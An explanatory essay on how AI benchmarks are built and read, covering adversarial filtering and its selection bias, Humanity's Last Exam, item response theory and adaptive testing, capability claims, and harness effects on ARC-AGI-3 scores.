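In one example, the passage explains that melee weapons are for hand-to-hand combat, unlike ranged weapons. The writer's statement was "Melee weapons are good for ranged and hand-to-hand combat." The model accepted it as correct. Two of the three people who checked the statement agreed with the writer that it was incorrect, and the third thought it was neither correct nor incorrect.

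A language model can also write the questions, as in Brown and colleagues' work on task elicitation. They found, for example, that o3-mini tended to make things up when its input repeated a false statement. A finding like this is useful because a tester can then write new questions about the suspected weakness and keep all of them, including those the model gets right.

### What selection does to a score

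Suppose a tester has a bank of 1,000 questions for a model. The model has a 0.9 chance of answering each of the first 500 correctly and a 0.3 chance on each of the other 500. The tester runs the model once and keeps the questions it misses. The table shows the expected numbers.

| | Questions | Chance of a right answer | Missed and kept | Right on a fresh attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easier half | 500 | 0.9 | 50 | 45 |
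| Harder half | 500 | 0.3 | 350 | 105 |
| Total | 1,000 | 0.6 on average | 400 | 150 |

The model's score on the 400 kept questions is zero because the tester kept only the ones it missed. If it tries them again, it should get 150 right, a score of 0.375, compared with 0.6 on the whole bank. So the new test is harder, since seven-eighths of its questions come from the harder half of the bank. But the zero is an artefact, because the model had bad luck on the first attempt and there is no reason to expect the same bad luck on the second.

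The same calculation works for any bank. A question that the model answers correctly with probability p has a 1 − p chance of being in the new test, and then a chance p of a right answer on the fresh attempt. The expected score is therefore the average of p(1 − p) divided by the average of 1 − p. If μ is the average of p over the whole bank and σ² is its variance, this equals

μ − σ²/(1 − μ)

In the example, that is 0.6 − 0.09/0.4 = 0.375. If every question had the same 0.6 chance of being answered correctly, the variance would be zero and the fresh score would still be 0.6, because the model would have failed the selected questions only by chance.

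At the other extreme, a *deterministic* model always gives the same answer to the same question. Each p is then 0 or 1, and the formula gives a fresh score of zero. The failures are repeatable, so the tester has found 400 questions that this model can't get right as worded. But the zero adds no information, because the tester chose the questions knowing the model would fail them. The useful result is that the model missed 400 out of 1,000.

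The tester could ask each question twice and keep only those the model misses both times. That leaves about 5 of the easier questions and 245 of the harder ones, with an expected fresh score of 0.312. More repetitions would remove nearly all the easier questions, but they can't bring the expected fresh score below 0.3.

Selection also distorts comparisons between models. Suppose a second model has the opposite strengths, with a 0.3 chance of answering each of the first 500 questions correctly and a 0.9 chance on each of the others. Like the first model, it averages 0.6 on the whole bank. On the 400 questions that the first model missed, the second should get 15 + 315 = 330 right, for a score of 0.825. That is more than twice what the first model should score on a fresh attempt at the same questions.

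### Rankings that depend on the filter

Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, looked for these distortions in practice. They filtered four datasets with AFLite, using each of 18 language models in turn, then tested separately trained copies of all 18 on every filtered set. The models are much less capable than current ones, but the selection effect does not depend on a model's age.

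Filtering made the tests much harder. Most models scored between 80% and 90% on MNLI, a larger dataset similar to SNLI. After the researchers filtered it with their strongest model, no model scored above 45%, while random guessing would score about 33%. Scores fell less on two multiple-choice datasets.

The order of the models also changed from one filter to the next. On MNLI and SNLI, the strongest filters left all the models within about ten points of each other, so a few lucky answers could move a model several places. On the multiple-choice datasets, stronger models still tended to rank higher, though the exact order varied. The changes in order are therefore partly noise, which a tester could reduce with more questions.

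Adding more questions wouldn't remove the extra disadvantage to the filtering model. When the filter and the tested model came from the same *pretrained* model (the network before its final training for the task), the tested model nearly always fell several places in the ranking and never rose. The only models that didn't fall were the weakest, which were already near the bottom.

ANLI shows the same pattern. In the table, both models have the same training data, from SNLI and MNLI.

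| Model | MNLI | ANLI round 1, written against BERT | ANLI round 2, written against RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 86.7% | 0% | 28.9% |
| RoBERTa | 90.8% | 47.6% | 25.4% |

RoBERTa does better on the ordinary test and far better in round 1, but slightly worse in round 2. The writers in round 2 attacked versions of RoBERTa that had additional training, so this RoBERTa is related to the models they attacked but isn't one of them.

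Five people had labelled each question in MNLI and SNLI, and Phang and colleagues found that the stronger the filter, the less those people agreed about the questions that remained. Some of these questions may be hard or ambiguous, and others may have the wrong label.

When a test keeps only the questions a model failed, using a better model leaves a larger share of questions with wrong answer keys. Suppose 20 of 1,000 questions have a wrong answer key, and a good model fails all 20 because it gives the true answer. If it gets 90% of the other 980 right, it misses 98, and about 17% of the kept questions are faulty. If it gets 99% right, it misses only about 10, and about two-thirds of the kept questions are faulty.

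### A filter that a stronger model gets past

A filter that removes superficial clues should ideally remove them for every model. In August 2026, Ovcharov tested this in *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* with 11,990 four-option questions from Ukraine's exam for appellate judges. Models saw only the answer options. Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, still picked the right one 38.3% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

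A model may be able to pick the right option without seeing the question, because the options are full legal statements. For example, one question asks what a child under 14 may do independently. The right option is "perform minor everyday transactions", and a wrong one is "perform various everyday transactions". A model that knows the civil code could recognize the first phrase.

Haiku saw each set of options eight times, in random orders. Ovcharov removed the questions Haiku got right at least five times, which left 8,128. The table shows how Haiku and some of the held-out models did on the remaining questions. The last column comes from a sample of 400.

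| Model | Question hidden | Question shown |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 (the filter) | 20.4% | 57.5% |
| GPT-5.6 | 51.5% | 95.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 32.0% | 74.0% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 25.7% | 66.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 29.2% | 42.6% |

Judging by Haiku's score, the filter had worked, but GPT-5.6 got more than half of the remaining questions right without seeing them, and Gemini 3.1 Pro later scored 49.3%. Llama scored 29.2% largely by choosing option A, which it did 92% of the time and which was correct for 29% of the questions. Ovcharov subtracted the score each model would get from its preference for certain positions and found that ten of the first twelve held-out models gained at most 1.5 points from the options.

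The filter detected clues that other models can use. On a sample of the questions it removed, eleven of the twelve held-out models picked the right option 52% to 79% of the time with the question hidden. But the filter could not detect the clues that GPT-5.6 used but Haiku did not.

Haiku is a good example of a nearly deterministic model. Ovcharov ran it twice more on the 8,128 kept questions, and it gave the same answer to each question both times. It scored 20.6%, still worse than guessing. A fresh attempt therefore doesn't always undo the selection effect, so a tester also needs held-out models.

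Ovcharov recommends filtering with several models from different companies. That should catch more clues, but a later model may still use ones the filter missed. Changing the question format worked better. In LEXam, a benchmark of Swiss law exams, the four-option questions have answers such as "i and iii", which refer to a list in the question. With the question hidden, GPT-5.6 scored 22.8%, no better than guessing, because the options contained no clues to the answer.

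### Does filtering hide the ability it should measure?

Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, accept that many benchmarks had become too easy, but argue that adversarial filtering obscures the abilities a benchmark should measure. Filtering removes questions about whatever the filtering model already does well, even if it is essential to the task. Suppose a railway is testing chatbots and drops every question that one of them answers correctly. If that chatbot handles ordinary refunds perfectly, no questions about them will remain, and another chatbot that gets every ordinary refund wrong could score highest by knowing the rules for sleeper trains.

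They also worry about incentives, because a developer can get a high score with a model that makes fewer errors than the filtering model or with one that makes different errors. The benchmark therefore rewards models that are "different without being better", such as the invented model with the opposite strengths, which scored 0.825.

Bowman, in *Why Adversarially-Collected Test Sets Don't Work as Benchmarks*, adds that a tester could do the same to people by keeping only the questions a person got wrong. Anyone who makes some mistakes would score zero on such a test. Since even a fluent speaker could score zero on a language test made this way, its scores don't measure the ability to understand language.

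In one defence of these methods, Le Bras and colleagues argue that AFLite mostly removes questions with misleading clues, so the lower scores are more accurate. On SNLI, RoBERTa's accuracy fell from 92.6% to 62.6% after filtering, while human accuracy fell only from 88.1% to 77.8%. RoBERTa's larger drop is weaker evidence than it seems, because the filter targeted RoBERTa and not people. Even a filter that kept questions RoBERTa got wrong by chance would lower its score more than people's.

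The evidence from training is better. One copy of RoBERTa was trained on all 550,000 SNLI examples and another on the 182,000 that survived a milder AFLite filter. On the three parts of HANS, a separate benchmark designed to catch models that rely on shortcuts, the copy trained on less data scored 94.1%, 46.3% and 38.5%, compared with 88.4%, 28.2% and 21.7% for the other. AFLite had apparently removed many examples that teach shortcuts. The benefit was smaller for photographs. A model trained on filtered pictures scored 10.4% on a difficult test, better than the 8.5% from a random set of the same size but worse than the 20.6% from the full set.

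Nie and colleagues reply that ANLI's failures aren't specific to one model. In rounds 2 and 3, the writers faced a model drawn at random from a group, and the groups scored only 19.3% and 20.4% on the resulting tests. Guessing would be expected to score 33%, so the questions must have misled the models. The selection effect explains part of this, because each model in the group had failed some of the questions. But BERT also scored below 33% in both rounds, although the writers were trying to fool RoBERTa, so the two models probably shared some of the weakness.

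The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Bowman thinks collecting failures is promising for training models, studying their behaviour and comparing the robustness of a known set of models. He and Dahl also suggest competitions that compare how hard it is to find valid failures in each system. Such competitions avoid the selection effect because the result is the effort needed to find failures, not a score on them.

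ANLI's records show roughly how this would work. The share of writers' attempts on Wikipedia passages that produced a confirmed failure fell from 8.1% in round 2 to 6.9% in round 3, which used a stronger model and the same limit of ten tries. This modest improvement is more believable than the change from 19.3% to 20.4%, which was measured on two different sets of failures.

### What the early scores on Humanity's Last Exam showed

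*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) collected questions from nearly 1,000 expert contributors on more than a hundred subjects, from ancient languages to mathematics. The organizers offered $500,000 in prizes. Before submitting a question, each contributor had to try it on GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, plus two relatives of o1 if the question had no picture. A short-answer question passed only if every model got it wrong, while a multiple-choice question could pass if one model got it right, to allow for a lucky guess. About 13,000 questions passed, out of more than 70,000 attempts, and went to expert reviewers. The public benchmark has 2,500 questions.

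| Model | Used to screen questions | Score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Yes | 2.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Yes | 4.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Yes | 4.6% |
| o1 | Yes | 8.0% |
| Grok 2 | No | 3.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | No | 6.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (text questions only) | No | 8.5% |
| o3-mini (text questions only) | No | 13.4% |

The best early score on the full benchmark was therefore 8%, from a model used to help choose the questions. Phan and colleagues acknowledge that the low scores are "partially by design". They attribute the scores above zero to randomness in the models' answers, as in the example of the fresh attempt, and warn that small changes near zero are weak evidence of progress. About 24% of the questions are multiple-choice with at least five options, so guessing on those alone would earn at most 4.8% on average. Four of the eight models scored less than that.

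The best evidence that the questions were hard in themselves comes from Grok 2 and DeepSeek-R1, whose companies had no model in the screening. They scored 3.0% and 8.5%. If the screening had mainly selected questions that models missed through bad luck or the quirks of a few models, these two should have scored much higher. The early scores therefore showed that experts could write thousands of questions that nearly every leading model of the time answered incorrectly.

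The scores did not show what share of expert questions those models could answer. Most of the 70,000 attempts failed to produce a question that passed the screen, and the successful ones came from people trying to write something difficult. A score of 8% also doesn't mean that a model has 8% of an expert's ability, since few experts could answer questions far outside their own field.

The table also doesn't reliably show which early model was better. On text questions, DeepSeek-R1 scored 8.5% and o1 scored 7.8%, but o1 had failed nearly all of those questions during screening, in which DeepSeek-R1 took no part. DeepSeek-R1 might therefore have led by 0.7 points even if o1 were slightly stronger.

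Selection also affects the results on confidence. Phan and colleagues found that the models' stated confidence differed from their accuracy by 73 to 89 percentage points, using an average that gives large gaps more weight. But suppose a deterministic model says it is 90% sure of its answers to 1,000 questions and gets 900 right. Its confidence is perfectly accurate, yet on a test made of its 100 errors it would be 90% sure and always wrong. The early models probably were overconfident, since DeepSeek-R1 had a gap of 73 points without having helped choose the questions, but the gap on a filtered test exaggerates how overconfident they were.

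Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports that the model scored 74.2% with tools in November 2026. The early models had no tools, and the organizers have corrected or removed some questions since the first release, so this score isn't exactly comparable with the early ones. But bad luck during screening can't explain the rise, because the early scores already came from fresh attempts at the questions. Most of the rise must come from better models and their use of tools. The questions that every screening model failed in 2024 were hard for the models of that time, but passing the screen didn't indicate that they would stay hard.

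At scores this high, the quality of the answer key matters more than the original filter. Phan and colleagues estimate that experts disagree with 15.4% of the public answers. If the experts are right in all those cases, a model that always gave the true answer would score about 85%, and much of the gap between Claude Fable 5.2 and a perfect score would come from errors in the answer key.

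## Tests that match their difficulty to the model

A test can choose questions based on a model's earlier answers without distorting its result. The GRE and GMAT, two admission exams for graduate study, have used *computerized adaptive tests*, in which each answer affects how hard the next question is. They gave candidates different questions but reported everyone's results on one scale. Researchers now use the same method on AI models. It works only if the tester knows in advance how hard each question is.

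### One scale for models and questions

Item response theory gives every question a *difficulty* and every test-taker an *ability*, both on the same scale. In its simplest version, which Georg Rasch published in 1960, the chance that a model passes a question is

σ(θ − b), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

Here θ is the model's ability and b is the question's difficulty. The model's chance of passing depends only on the difference between them. It is 50% for a question at the model's own level, 73% for one that is 1 unit easier, and 88% for one that is 2 units easier.

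Suppose a railway tests Chatbot A, with an ability of 1, and Chatbot B, with an ability of −1. Each gets questions whose difficulty matches its ability. The table shows each chatbot's expected score on its own questions and on the other's.

| | A's questions (difficulty 1) | B's questions (difficulty −1) |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot A | 50% | 88% |
| Chatbot B | 12% | 50% |

Both chatbots pass half of their own questions, so their raw scores are equal. But A's questions are 2 units harder, so A's ability is 2 units higher. The tester can work out how each chatbot would score on the other's questions without giving it those questions.

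The tester must first measure the difficulty of each question, a step called *calibration*. The tester gives the questions to a group of other models or people, then finds the abilities and difficulties that make the group's answers most probable.

Rasch's formula assumes that all questions separate strong models from weak ones equally well. The *two-parameter model*, σ(a(θ − b)), gives each question its own *discrimination* a, which is high if the chance of passing rises steeply with ability. The *three-parameter model* also allows for lucky guesses.

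### Finding a model's level

An adaptive test repeats four steps:

1. Estimate the model's ability from its answers so far.
2. Pick the unused question that would give the most information about that ability.
3. Ask the question and mark the answer.
4. Stop if the estimate is precise enough or the search budget has run out. Otherwise, return to step 1.

Under Rasch's formula, a question's *information* is p(1 − p), where p is the model's chance of passing. This is highest when p is 0.5, so the tester picks the question whose difficulty is closest to the current estimate of the model's ability. That estimate is the ability at which the expected number of passes equals the actual number. If the model has passed everything so far, no finite ability fits, so the tester asks harder questions until the model fails one.

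| Question | Difficulty | Result | New estimate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Pass | None yet | – |
| 2 | 1 | Pass | None yet | – |
| 3 | 2 | Fail | 1.8 | 1.3 |
| 4 | 1.8 | Fail | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| 5 | 1.2 | Pass | 1.7 | 1.0 |

After the third question, the tested model's estimated level is 1.8 because a model at that level has chances of 86%, 69% and 45% of passing the three questions. These chances add up to 2, the number of questions the tested model passed.

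The standard error is 1 divided by the square root of the total information. To get a standard error of 0.3, the tester needs total information of 1/0.3², or about 11.1. Questions that match the model's ability give 0.25 each, so the test needs about 45 of them. Questions that the model passes 88% of the time give 0.105 each, so the test would need about 106.

A medical test came close to this figure. In *Leveraging Computerized Adaptive Testing for Cost-effective Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Zheng, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested 38 models with a secret bank of 2,815 multiple-choice questions, which more than 40,000 medical students had already answered. The test stopped when the standard error of a model's estimated ability reached 0.3, which took 1.3% of the bank, or about 37 questions. The resulting estimates correlated at 0.988 with those from the full bank.

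### Why choosing the questions does no harm

The probability of everything that happens in an adaptive test is a product with two factors for each question:

P(the tester picks this question, given the earlier answers) × P(the model gives this answer, given θ and b)

The first factor doesn't depend on the ability θ, because the tester sees only the earlier answers. When the tester compares two possible abilities, these factors are the same for both and cancel out. The most probable ability is therefore the same as if the tester had chosen those questions in advance. In *A General Framework for Modeling Missing Data Due to Item Selection*, Jewsbury, Lu and van Rijn call selection based on earlier answers *internal*, as opposed to selection based on outside information, such as a person's level of education.

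An adaptive test uses each answer to choose the next question, and it keeps every answer in the record. Keeping only the questions that a model failed is different, because it discards the passes. Suppose a chatbot passes 20 of 40 questions at difficulty 1, so its estimated ability is 1. If the tester throws away the 20 passes, only failures remain, and the estimate falls to minus infinity.

The cancellation doesn't prove that the estimate gets closer to the truth as the test gets longer, because the choice of each question depends on luck in earlier answers. Chang and Ying (2009) proved in *Nonlinear sequential designs for logistic item response theory models* that the estimate does get closer under Rasch's formula. If questions of every difficulty are available, the estimate's variance after n questions approaches 4/n, as low as if the tester had known the model's ability from the start.

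They also found that the two-parameter model can give a wrong estimate if the discriminations rise without limit (1, 8, 27, 64 and so on), because each answer moves the estimate less than the last. After an unlucky start, the estimate can stay more than 1 unit too low even if the test-taker answers every later question correctly. Real questions don't have such discriminations, so a tester can avoid the problem by setting an upper limit on them.

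Errors in calibration are a more practical concern. A tester who always picks the question with the highest estimated discrimination will tend to pick questions whose discrimination is overestimated, just as a benchmark built from a model's failures will tend to include questions the model failed by chance. Van der Linden and Glas, in *Cross-validating item parameter estimation in adaptive testing*, warn that adaptive testing is likely to select for such errors. The reported standard error would then be too small.

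### How many questions it saves

*Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues, 2025) introduced *Fluid Benchmarking*, a method that uses the two-parameter model. The researchers calibrated six existing benchmarks on 102 language models, then tested snapshots saved during the training of six other models. They measured the error in predicting a snapshot's rank on one benchmark from its result on another benchmark of the same skill. They also measured how much results fluctuated between successive snapshots, relative to overall progress. Lower values are better on both measures.

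| Method | Rank error, 10 questions | Rank error, 500 questions | Fluctuation, 10 questions | Fluctuation, 500 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random questions, share correct | 20.0 | 9.1 | 29.0 | 10.2 |
| Random questions, ability | 14.1 | 8.4 | 18.2 | 10.9 |
| Adaptive questions, ability | 10.1 | 8.3 | 10.7 | 4.9 |

Ten adaptive questions predicted ranks almost as well as 500 random ones. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, adaptive selection predicted ranks better and fluctuated less than random selection, with one-fiftieth as many questions. With 500 questions, adaptive selection barely improved the ranking but still halved the fluctuation.

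The adaptive method also avoided questions with wrong answer keys. In 100-question tests, these questions appeared about once per hundred adaptive tests, compared with an average of 75 times per hundred random tests. Strong models often fail a question with a wrong key, so calibration gives it a low discrimination and the adaptive method rarely picks it.

*Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes *ATLAS*, a method that first appeared in November 2025. *ATLAS* uses the three-parameter model and a much larger calibration group of more than 3,000 models. It picks each question at random from the five most informative, to avoid relying on the same few, and stops once it has used at least 30 questions and reached a chosen standard error. On HellaSwag, a test of common sense, it used an average of 41 of the 5,600 questions. Its estimates differed from those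 based on the full bank by an average of 0.157 units, compared with 0.240 for 100 random questions. The gain was small on WinoGrande, where 70 adaptive questions gave an average error of 0.155 and 100 random ones gave 0.167.

ATLAS targeted a standard error of 0.1 in these tests. If that figure were accurate, the adaptive and full-bank estimates should have differed by about 0.08 on average, half the difference found on HellaSwag. Calibration errors could explain the gap, although the two estimates also used slightly different formulas. On TruthfulQA, a test of factual accuracy, the average difference was only 0.064.

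Models with the same share of correct answers can also receive different ability scores. Two models both got 83.3% of WinoGrande right, but one received an ability score of 1.2 and the other 0.6, because the first did better on the harder questions. A railway whose passengers mostly ask easy questions might reasonably prefer the second, which did better on the easier ones.

Calibration has a cost too. Balkır, Pernthaller and colleagues (2026), in *Confident Rankings with Fewer Items*, ranked models using 2% of the full testing budget, but estimate that calibration pays for itself only after about 70 models. Their method saves questions by stopping once it is confident of the order. The probability that A is better than B is roughly

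Φ( (θ_A − θ_B) / √(SE_A² + SE_B²) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If both standard errors are 0.3, a gap of 2 units makes the order practically certain, while a gap of 0.3 makes it only 76% likely.

### Adding harder questions to the scale

An adaptive test needs questions near the model's level, but a new model may be too capable for any question in the bank to measure. *Dynamic Boundary Evaluation*, which Wang and colleagues proposed in May 2026, searches for new questions that the model passes about half the time. These questions have no difficulty rating yet, so the researchers use a panel of nine older models to place them on the existing scale.

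The panel of nine models first calibrates the original question bank. Each model tries each question 40 times, and a Rasch fit to the results estimates the models' abilities and the questions' difficulties. When the search finds new questions for a new model, the panel also tries each of those 40 times. The panel's abilities stay fixed, so only the new questions' difficulties need to be estimated.

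For example, suppose a panel model with an ability of 1 passes a new question in 5 of 40 attempts. That 12.5% pass rate puts the question's difficulty 1.95 units above the model's ability, at 2.95. If a second panel model, with an ability of 0, passes the question in 2 of 40 attempts, its results put the difficulty at 2.94. The two estimates differ by only 0.01, so a new model that passes the question half the time has an ability of about 2.9.

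Wang and colleagues built a separate scale for each of four behaviours, including refusing harmful requests and following detailed instructions, and tested five new models on every scale. When a model's ability was within the panel's range, the adaptive estimate differed from the estimate from the whole original question bank by an average of 0.13 to 0.24 units, depending on the behaviour. Outside that range, the average difference was as high as 0.74 units before the search added new questions.

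The new questions narrowed the gap between the adaptive and whole-bank ability estimates more for some models than for others. On harmful requests, the panel's abilities ranged from −0.76 to 1.05. Falcon-H1R-7B's estimated ability was 4.91 on the adaptive test and 3.60 on the whole bank. Adding 47 new questions to each changed the estimates to 3.12 and 3.28, which reduced the gap from 1.31 to 0.16. But for phi-4, the gap only shrank from 0.57 to 0.54. The reported standard errors, which were below 0.05, greatly understate the uncertainty because they treat the question difficulties as exactly known.

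### When the scale stops working

Each scale assumes that a single number can describe a model's ability. Under Rasch's formula, the three railway chatbots with one fault each would get the same ability because each passes two of the three tests, so the number wouldn't show which fault a chatbot has. Dynamic Boundary Evaluation had a related problem with one of its own panel models, a small version of DeepSeek-R1. The search found questions about harmful requests that this model passed about half the time, but the panel's difficulty ratings implied that it should pass 83% of them. Something other than general difficulty must have made those questions hard for it.

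Zheng and colleagues checked that a single main ability could explain the answers to their medical questions, but only for human students. The same scale may not suit language models.

The difficulty estimates must also hold for models unlike those used for calibration. Li and colleagues tested this on ARC, a set of science questions. ATLAS's average error was 0.084 when one group of models was randomly split into calibration and test sets. It rose to 0.091 for a family of models with a different design, and to 0.126 for models released after the calibration group. In *Are We Testing Too Much?*, a survey of 119 papers, Ling, Lin and colleagues (2026) say that methods based on past answers may lose much of their advantage over randomly chosen questions when new models are far better than the old ones.

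Difficulties can change easily, for example when a test is translated. In *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026) gave about 100 models the same questions in several languages. For grade-school maths, the order of difficulty in one language had an average correlation of only 0.50 with the order in another, and the correlation between French and Telugu was 0.19. The average correlation for discriminations was even lower, at about 0.10. A tester who calibrates in English should therefore check the difficulties again before testing a chatbot in Telugu.

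The calibration group must cover the range of abilities the tester wants to measure. Hofmann and colleagues point out that questions all their calibration models failed get practically the same maximum difficulty, so the test can't separate models beyond that point. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) found that removing the stronger reference models hurt predictions much more than removing the weaker ones. A calibration group will pass questions far above its best model's ability too rarely to measure their difficulty well. If that model has an ability of 1 and the questions have a difficulty of 5, it will pass each question less than once in 40 attempts on average.

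Leaked questions cause a different error, because a model that has memorized the answers gets them right much more often than their calibrated difficulties predict. In a test of 40 questions, a few leaks can noticeably raise the model's estimated ability, but item response theory can help detect them. In *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, Land and Bikel (2026) looked for questions on which stronger models were more likely to disagree with the official answer, a sign that the answer is wrong. One model built to score other models' answers agreed with these wrong answers 78% of the time, compared with 38% for similar models. It may have seen the questions in training, or its developers may have tuned it too closely to the benchmark.

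### Failures the test never looks for

Even if all these assumptions hold, an adaptive test of this kind is very unlikely to find a rare but severe failure. A question that a model passes 999 times in 1,000 gives about 1/250 as much information as one it passes half the time, so the tester has no reason to ask it, even though the one failure could cause harm.

Calibration may remove the questions that would reveal such a failure. ATLAS discards any question that more than 95% of the calibration models answer correctly. Dynamic Boundary Evaluation keeps a question only if at least one panel model passes it between 20% and 80% of the time. This rule removes a question that eight models always pass and the ninth always fails, an example given by Wang and colleagues. The question is useless for measuring difficulty, but it could be the most important one in the bank for someone considering the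 ninth model.

This matters more now that researchers also use the method to test safety, as in *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026). The estimated ability can show which of two models usually handles harmful requests better, but finding a request that the better model handles badly takes an adaptive attack. An adaptive test made of Go problems would similarly miss a weakness in the Go program KataGo. KataGo would quickly move on to problems that challenge professionals, so the test would never include the rings of stones that amateurs can handle and KataGo can't.

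## Claims about what a model can and cannot do

The claim that KataGo can't handle those rings is convincing partly because it still lost most of its games when researchers gave it plenty of time to search. If they had tested it only without search, a critic could fairly have said that the test kept KataGo from playing at full strength.

To show that a model can do something, a tester needs one way of asking that works. The claim that it can't do something covers every way of asking. Let E be the set of ways a tester could ask within some search budget, including prompts, tools and extra training. Let S(m, t, e) be the success rate of model m on task t when the tester asks in way e, and let s be the rate that counts as being able to do the task. Then:

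- **Can:** there is an e in E with S(m, t, e) ≥ s.
- **Cannot:** for every e in E, S(m, t, e) < s.

The claim that a model cannot do a task has the same form as the claim that a defence is secure. One success refutes it, however much tuning that success took. A failure with an untuned prompt is weak evidence for it, just as the failure of an old attack is weak evidence that a new defence is secure.

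The budget is essential, because a tester could teach a model almost anything with unlimited extra training. The right budget depends on who is relying on the claim. A railway that will use a chatbot in one setup can test just that setup. A company that says its model can't help anyone build a weapon has to consider everything people with access to it might try.

### A prompt can contain the answer

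Tuning can also produce successes that mean very little. Some prompt will work for any question, because the prompt may contain the answer, as in "A single to the coast costs £14. What does a single to the coast cost?" The claim worth making is that one prompt or tool setup, fixed before the tester sees the answers, works across the tasks in the test class.

When a tester tries many prompts and keeps the one that scores best, that prompt can supply answers the model doesn't know, even if nobody wrote them into it. Suppose a chatbot knows nothing about ten yes-or-no questions, and each small change to the prompt produces a new set of random answers. A tester who tries 1,000 prompts has a 62% chance of finding one that gets all ten right. With the same prompt, the chatbot would get about five out of ten new questions right.

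There is a limit to how much luck of this kind can add. If a tester tries K prompts on n independently drawn questions and keeps the best, its score overstates its true success rate on average by at most

√( ln K / (2n) )

which is the same expression that limits the error of a learner choosing from a set of rules. The tester who raised the railway chatbot's score from 70% to 88% tried a dozen prompts on 100 questions, so the limit is about 11 points. Even then the best prompt would be right about 77% of the time, so some of the improvement is probably real. With 10,000 automatically generated prompts the limit would be 21 points, and the whole gain could be luck. Scoring the chosen prompt on fresh questions removes the problem.

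Extra training is harder to judge, since it can teach a skill as well as reveal one. The amount of training helps show which happened. If three worked examples raise a model's score on thousands of varied maths problems from 10% to 60%, the model must already have had most of the skill, because three examples can't teach that much mathematics. If the same gain takes a million examples, the model may have learned the mathematics from them.

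### Fifty tries

A model that succeeds on 5% of its attempts at a task has a 92% chance (1 − 0.95⁵⁰) of succeeding at least once in 50 independent attempts. Whether 5% or 92% better describes what the model can do depends mainly on whether someone can recognize a successful attempt.

If the task is to prove a theorem, a proof checker can reject the bad attempts and keep a good one, so the user gets a proof 92% of the time. The same is true of software with thorough automatic tests. But a passenger who receives 50 different refund amounts has no way to pick the right one, so the 5% figure is the relevant one for that passenger. Attackers often need only one success, and a failed attempt may have no consequences for them. One success in 50 is not useful, however, if each failure deletes a customer's files.

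Evaluators also need to compare the result with random guessing. Fifty random guesses at a four-option question will almost certainly include the right answer, so a best-of-50 score on a multiple-choice test shows nothing about the model's ability. A correct proof of a hard theorem is evidence of ability, because random text would almost never produce one.

Two models with the same average success rate can have very different best-of-50 scores, the share of tasks solved at least once in 50 attempts. One model might have a 5% chance of solving each task, while another always solves 5% of the tasks and never solves the rest. Both average 5% on a single attempt, but with 50 attempts the first solves about 92% of the tasks and the second still solves 5%. A tester therefore has to repeat each task to measure a best-of-many score.

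The same arithmetic applies to claims that a model cannot do something. A model with a 5% success rate has about an 8% chance of failing all 50 attempts, so 50 failures in a row don't rule out an ability that would almost certainly show up at least once in 200 attempts.

### One model, two scores on ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small video games from the ARC Prize Foundation, which François Chollet co-founded. A model sees a grid of coloured cells and a list of legal actions, and has to work out the rules and the goal for itself. Its score depends on how many actions it uses compared with people playing for the first time. A score of 100% means the model finished every level of every game at least as efficiently as the human baseline.

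The model needs a *harness*, which is software that shows it the game, passes on its moves and controls what it can remember. In July 2026, OpenAI investigated why its model GPT-5.6 Sol did badly. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the official harness threw away the model's private reasoning after every move. It also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. The model could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind those moves. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced the dropped messages with summaries, the score on the 25 public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much output.

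ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes the two harnesses the foundation now uses. In the standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it selects. The other, a "provider adapter", preserves the model's reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. The table also includes the later results from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*.

| Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
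|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |

In *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, Mowshowitz (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2's standard score as 79% in November. That score puts it well ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra on the same harness.

The 100% score supports the claim that GPT-6.2 Astra can work out these games and play them as efficiently as the baseline if it keeps its own reasoning. The adapter doesn't seem to supply the answers, since it is the same for every game and contains nothing about any of them. A bigger budget doesn't explain the higher score either. ARC Prize paid $18,817 for GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% with the adapter and $26,098 for its 62.7% in the standard harness, because a model that remembers its plans needs fewer moves and less reasoning. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness,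 not the model* points out that GPT-6 Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter even when its reasoning effort was set to "none", 34 points above its best score in the standard harness.

The 70.3% measures how well the model does when it can rely only on its notes. That matters to anyone who plans to run the model that way, but the score isn't evidence that the model can't solve the rest. Similarly, we don't usually conclude that someone can't play chess just because they would lose if they forgot their plan after every move.

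The 79% supports the claim that Claude Fable 5.2 beats GPT-6.2 Astra when both use the standard harness. It doesn't show which would win if each had its best setup, and comparing 79% with 100% would be a mistake. TNW admits it made this kind of mistake in its own coverage when it compared GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% with the adapter to GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% with the standard harness.

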